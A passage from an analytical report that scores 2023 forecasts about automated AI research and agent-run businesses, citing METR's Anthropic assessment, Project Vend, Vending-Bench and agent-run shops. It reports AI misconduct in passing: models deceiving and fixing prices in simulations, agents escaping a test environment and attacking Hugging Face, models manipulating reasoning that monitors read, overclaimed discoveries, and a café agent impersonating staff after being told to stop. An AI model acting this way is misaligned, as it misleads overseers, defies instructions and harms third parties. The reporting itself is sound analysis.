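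According to Kahn, the March 2028 researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It is much closer than the intern to what Leike wanted, but OpenAI still expects it to work under human supervision. "Less human input" is not quantified, so scoring the target will require OpenAI to publish a number before March 2028, such as the share of research directions that people choose.

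### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies' own reports are weak evidence about automated research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

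METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result depends a good deal on the choices behind it:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
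| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may train less towards benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case its own series is the better guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that unreleased models matter as well. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

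Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the claim was limited to well-specified tasks. The models' poor results on METR's November tests of judgment are a reason to keep that limit.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If overall progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If overall progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4, AI's factor would be about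 1.3.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it lists what it could and couldn't discuss. It warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers can check the benchmark calculation, but that alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. For anything more precise, they have to trust METR's judgment.

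METR's review of Anthropic's own reporting, published alongside the assessment, is a reason to give that judgment some weight. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

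As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in its amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

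### How much work the AI is doing

Scoring a prediction of an automated researcher requires knowing how much of the work agents have taken over, because a tool such as a search engine can speed up a company's scientists without doing any science. The available figures for that share at Anthropic differ widely.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which by Leike's formula would mean that AI does about 92% of the work. If AI did only the 26% of work that Claude led in August, the same formula gives a speed-up of 1.35 times. The reported speed-up and the 26% share can both be right if Claude also helps a great deal with tasks that people lead, or if the pace changed between August and October. Otherwise the staff are probably overestimating, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

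Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold speed-up in researchers' labour also depends heavily on METR's estimate of overall progress. If progress became 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, her method implies that algorithms improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and that labour speeds up about 2.5 to 3 times, before allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. That is still a large gain, but one would expect gains of that sort from very good coding tools, without any automated researcher.

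Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a separate estimate in July. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that a researcher's output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if code and everything else contribute equally to research, and only code grows, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Agents write long-winded code, and if half of the new lines are padding, the same model gives a factor of two.

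Anthropic's account of its biggest jump in 2026 also counts against a large role for AI, at least until the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research, "not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who made the advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time. The analysis also quotes Anthropic's admission that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public. METR's finding covers the period up to October, so it is compatible with Anthropic's account if AI's contribution became large only after the jump.

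Google reached a different conclusion about its own work in the same month that METR finished at Anthropic. In its October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Decrypt's account of the report says that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

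The two companies may differ, since Anthropic has relied heavily on coding agents and has had the strongest models for much of the year. Google and METR also measured different things. Google looked for faster progress across the whole process, in which a slow step such as waiting for computing power can cancel out a gain in coding. METR compared benchmark scores, which measure the checkable work that agents do best. Google's finding is a self-assessment, like OpenAI's claim about its intern, although Google was reporting that it lacked a capability. The Google report is a reason not to judge the 2023 forecasts by one company's results.

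### Research results by agents

Some agents have now produced research results, and the best are impressive. In early November 2026, a system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. A doctoral student could have spent years on the problem without solving it, so measuring the task by human time makes little sense.

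The proof is good evidence that agents can work productively for days, and it is a harder test of originality than anything in OpenAI's definition of an intern. But people had already stated the conjecture and knew it mattered, and the proof checker Lean could confirm the answer. An alignment researcher usually has none of these advantages. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a normal part of safety research, its staff found none of the designs useful.

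Machine-learning research lies somewhere between the two, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores but must decide for themselves which ideas to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on graphics chips.

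This is early evidence based on a single paper. Its researchers chose to publish a method that worked, and a human team trying to match it from scratch might also have failed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents already do most of what a research scientist does. As Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests, anyone who hands research to agents also needs someone to check whether the reported discoveries are real.

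### What would settle the 2027 goal

Four years from the announcement is 5 July 2027. With the half-year margin used for the other forecasts, a scorer could call that date too early only if the problem was still unsolved in January 2028.

OpenAI said in a 2023 footnote that a solution must come with a case strong enough to persuade "the machine learning and safety community". This criterion is more than most goals of this kind offer, but it doesn't specify who belongs to the community or how many of them have to agree. A survey could settle this, for instance by asking researchers who publish on alignment and machine learning whether they accept a named solution, and counting the goal as met if two thirds of each group agree. The survey's author should fix the groups and the threshold before anyone announces a solution.

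On present evidence, the answer would be no. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that one of the main safety methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable because newer models can manipulate that reasoning or do without it. In July, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A company that needed such a pause is unlikely to have convinced the safety community a year later.

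The automated researcher could arrive closer to the predicted date. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If that happened, a scorer could rate the researcher "on time", though not the solution. However, Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude even when people supervise it, and the extrapolation covers AI research in general. Leike's standard was 99% of alignment researchers' work, and nobody publishes that share.

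A laboratory could measure the share of alignment work that agents can do by having its alignment staff log every task for a month, then recording which tasks agents finished without help and weighting each by the time it takes a person. Epoch AI's list of research activities, which OpenAI already uses to classify its agents' work, separates deciding what to work on from building, running and analysing. If agents did 95% of the work overall but only 10% of the deciding, that would be a large achievement by the standards of 2023, but people would still do most of the part of the job Filan asked about.

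## Scoring predictions that agents would run businesses

Predictions that agents would run businesses are easier to score than predictions that AI would solve alignment, because checking a bank balance doesn't take expert judgment. In July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published the million-dollar test that one of Manifold's markets is based on. Four months later, Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that everyone online would soon be able to have a personal agent. Agents have since run vending machines, a shop, a café and 15 small online companies, and nearly all of these businesses lost money.

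### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that the old Turing test had become too easy and wanted to test what an AI could achieve in the world. Starting with $100,000, the AI would have to act successfully on the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few ...". It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. People could approve some steps, open a bank account and sign documents.

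Suleyman wrote that "something like this could be as little as two years away", meaning July 2025. The words "could" and "as little as" make that only the earliest plausible date, so the forecast can't be scored as worded. Read as a plain two-year forecast, it was too early, because July 2025 passed 17 months ago and no published trial has come close to $1 million. He also thought there should probably be a pause before anyone put such a system into use, so his date was for when developers could build one.

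The date was very ambitious even if running a business were no harder than writing software. A few months of one person's full-time work is about 500 hours. To grow from GPT-4's time horizon of five minutes to 500 hours by July 2025, horizons would have had to double every 2.2 months, more than twice as fast as they did. At one doubling every five months, agents would reach 500 hours in mid-2028.

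Suleyman was more accurate about the obstacles. He thought developers still had to give agents a reliable memory and improve their planning so that they could combine many smaller goals into one. Poor memory caused problems in several of the later trials.

### What the test leaves open

"Make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. A shop that sells everything at cost can turn over $100,000 of stock ten times and reach $1 million in sales without earning anything. Fortune (2023) describes the version in Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* as an AI turning $100,000 into $1 million, which sounds more like profit. Doing that in six months would require the money to grow by 47% a month.

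Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test too, and that a simple script for picking investment funds could pass it given enough time. The script would miss the deadline, because money growing at 8% a year takes 30 years to increase tenfold. The objection about people is stronger, because if nearly every human entrepreneur would fail, an AI's failure is weak evidence that it runs a business worse than a human would.

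The test also has no rule on whether lucky successes count. If each agent has a 1% chance of succeeding, a company that funds 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one makes $1 million, but it has to invest $10 million. If the failed agents lose everything, 10% of the agents must succeed for the company to break even. A scorer should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and count the losses from all of them.

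Human approval is the hardest condition to define. Suleyman allowed it at "various points" but also wanted minimal oversight. A person who approves every decision and rejects the bad ones is doing much of the manager's job, even if the agent carries out the decisions. A trial would need to record how often people overruled the agent.

His test leaves signing to a human, so a person or company remains legally responsible. Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco shop, told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the business and had a board of advisers, but its creators had signed the lease. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), an article about an agent-run café, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH university asks who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning. An owner who may have to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to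 step in, so a trial with real customers is unlikely to run unsupervised.

### Project Vend

In June 2025 Anthropic described a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up the shop with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers on Slack and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves.

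Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but its shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, then brought them back within days.

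Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a clear improvement. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent, Claudius, better tools and added another agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

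People still did much of the work, including delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and checking every purchase before the agent could make it. They also prevented some costly mistakes. The two agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also accepted an employee as the real chief executive because of an unsupported claim about a vote.

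Anthropic's staff had also become easier customers, since they had grown tired of pressing for discounts. At the *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, reporters talked the machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the agents there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Profits in Anthropic's offices are therefore weak evidence that the same agent could survive customers who want to exploit it.

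### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

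The best models earn far less than the human estimate. In a competitive version reported in August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on the same busy street, and Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of the human estimate, but the estimate is for a machine without rivals, so the real gap is probably smaller.

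Agents can also raise their scores by behaving badly. The three models discussed prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models used deception to make more money. The company found no deception by Opus 4.8, which made less money but still joined price cartels. Real companies can be prosecuted for fixing prices, so some of the simulated profit would be unavailable to an honest shopkeeper.

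### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the agent projected a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Good Morning America reported that early on, rent was about $7,500 a month, and Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales.

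By September Luna had $60,000 left, a drop of $40,000. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of running the AI. The true loss may be larger, because five months' rent and the early stock add up to more than $50,000 before wages. Unless sales rose sharply, the $60,000 probably leaves out some costs.

Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' premise as a business with no human decision-makers. The agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. But SFGate reported that people still had to approve its decisions, and one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The clerk also called the agent a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

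In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. By May the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Mona had arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

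The daily routine went worse. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson said the agent forgot its past orders because of its limited context window, but that can't explain why it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes. Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

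The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days and token costs that often match or exceed the day's revenue. The café took in roughly $200 a day in its first weeks. Ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match that, so sales have probably fallen since the novelty wore off.

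### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The closest trial to Suleyman's test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) explains the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not receive help or send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

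All 15 businesses lost money, so all three models did worse than an agent that did nothing would have. A shop selling same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising.

This is good evidence that agents can now set up an online business without help, which AutoGPT could not do in 2023, but weak evidence about whether they can make a profit. Few new companies, whoever runs them, earn back within three days what they spend on advertising, and Suleyman allowed a few months and 100 times as much money. The 24-hour rule also leaves little time to design a product and find a manufacturer, which are a large part of his test.

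### Why a shop is harder than software of the same length

A task horizon of 12 hours may not be enough to run a shop, even though most of a shopkeeper's decisions take minutes, because the decisions depend on one another. Today's bread order leaves less cash for tomorrow, and a promise to one customer affects what the next one expects. An agent has to keep track of all this for months.

Feedback is also much slower in business than in programming. A programmer can run a test in seconds and undo a bad change. Suppose a café with ten customers a day tries a new menu that raises sales by 20%. Daily numbers vary by chance, and if customers arrive independently, the café needs about 22 days on each menu before the difference is twice its standard error. Learning whether that one decision was right would take about six weeks, and the weather or a holiday could still distort the comparison. As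 with METR's judgment tasks, no program can grade the choice when the agent makes it.

Dealing with people also makes running a business harder than writing code, because people may ask for discounts or invent an election to become chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful. That training is useful in an assistant, but it may have led Claudius to act like a friend who wants to be nice to customers, which can lose a shop money.

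Money limits how many times an agent can try to run a business. Someone can discard a coding agent's failures and run it again, but a business that fails uses up its capital and loses the customers and staff it let down.

### Early, or a test of something else?

Project Vend improved between its two phases within months, with only newer models, better tools and a few new procedures. This is the best evidence that Suleyman was merely early. Agents can already do most of the separate jobs on his list, such as finding suppliers, designing products and advertising. Some of their worst failures come from poor memory, and developers can reduce these by giving an agent a proper database of its orders and policies. If Suleyman was merely early, agents might run an ordinary small business competently by the end of the decade.

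The argument that the test measures something else is based on its use of profit as the outcome. A shop's profit depends on rent, location and demand as well as planning, and good planning can't make a street with few coffee drinkers a good location. Competition could also make the test harder as agents get better. If one agent could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million, thousands of people would run the same agent and compete the profit away.

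Both arguments are partly right, because Suleyman combined two claims. The claim that an agent would operate a company with little supervision looks several years too early. The $1 million target measures success in a market, and a fairer test would compare agents and human managers after a year of running similar shops on similar budgets. Anthropic similarly noted after the first phase that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost.

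### Gates's personal agents

In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (November 2023), Gates wrote that "in the next five years" people would stop using different apps for different tasks and instead tell their devices what they wanted. He defined an agent as software that responds to natural language and does many kinds of tasks using its knowledge of the user. The forecast runs to November 2028, so it is still open.

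Part of Gates's prediction has already come true. He promised assistants "far beyond today's technology", and the agents of 2026 are far beyond those of 2023, but people still use separate apps for most things. He also expected agents to make suggestions before the user asks (Fortune, 2023), whereas Pandey's account of Andon Market describes how hard it is for agents to act without a direct prompt.

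Gates's date is plausible on the current trend. Most errands take minutes, but they involve ordinary websites, where agents' horizons are much shorter than for software. METR's ratio for vision-based computer use would put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on these sites at about one or two minutes in February 2026. If the ratio holds and horizons keep doubling every five months, agents will do errands of one to three hours with 80% success by November 2028. People would still need to check the bookings of an assistant that gets one errand in five wrong, so whether Gates is right may depend on how much checking they are willing to do.
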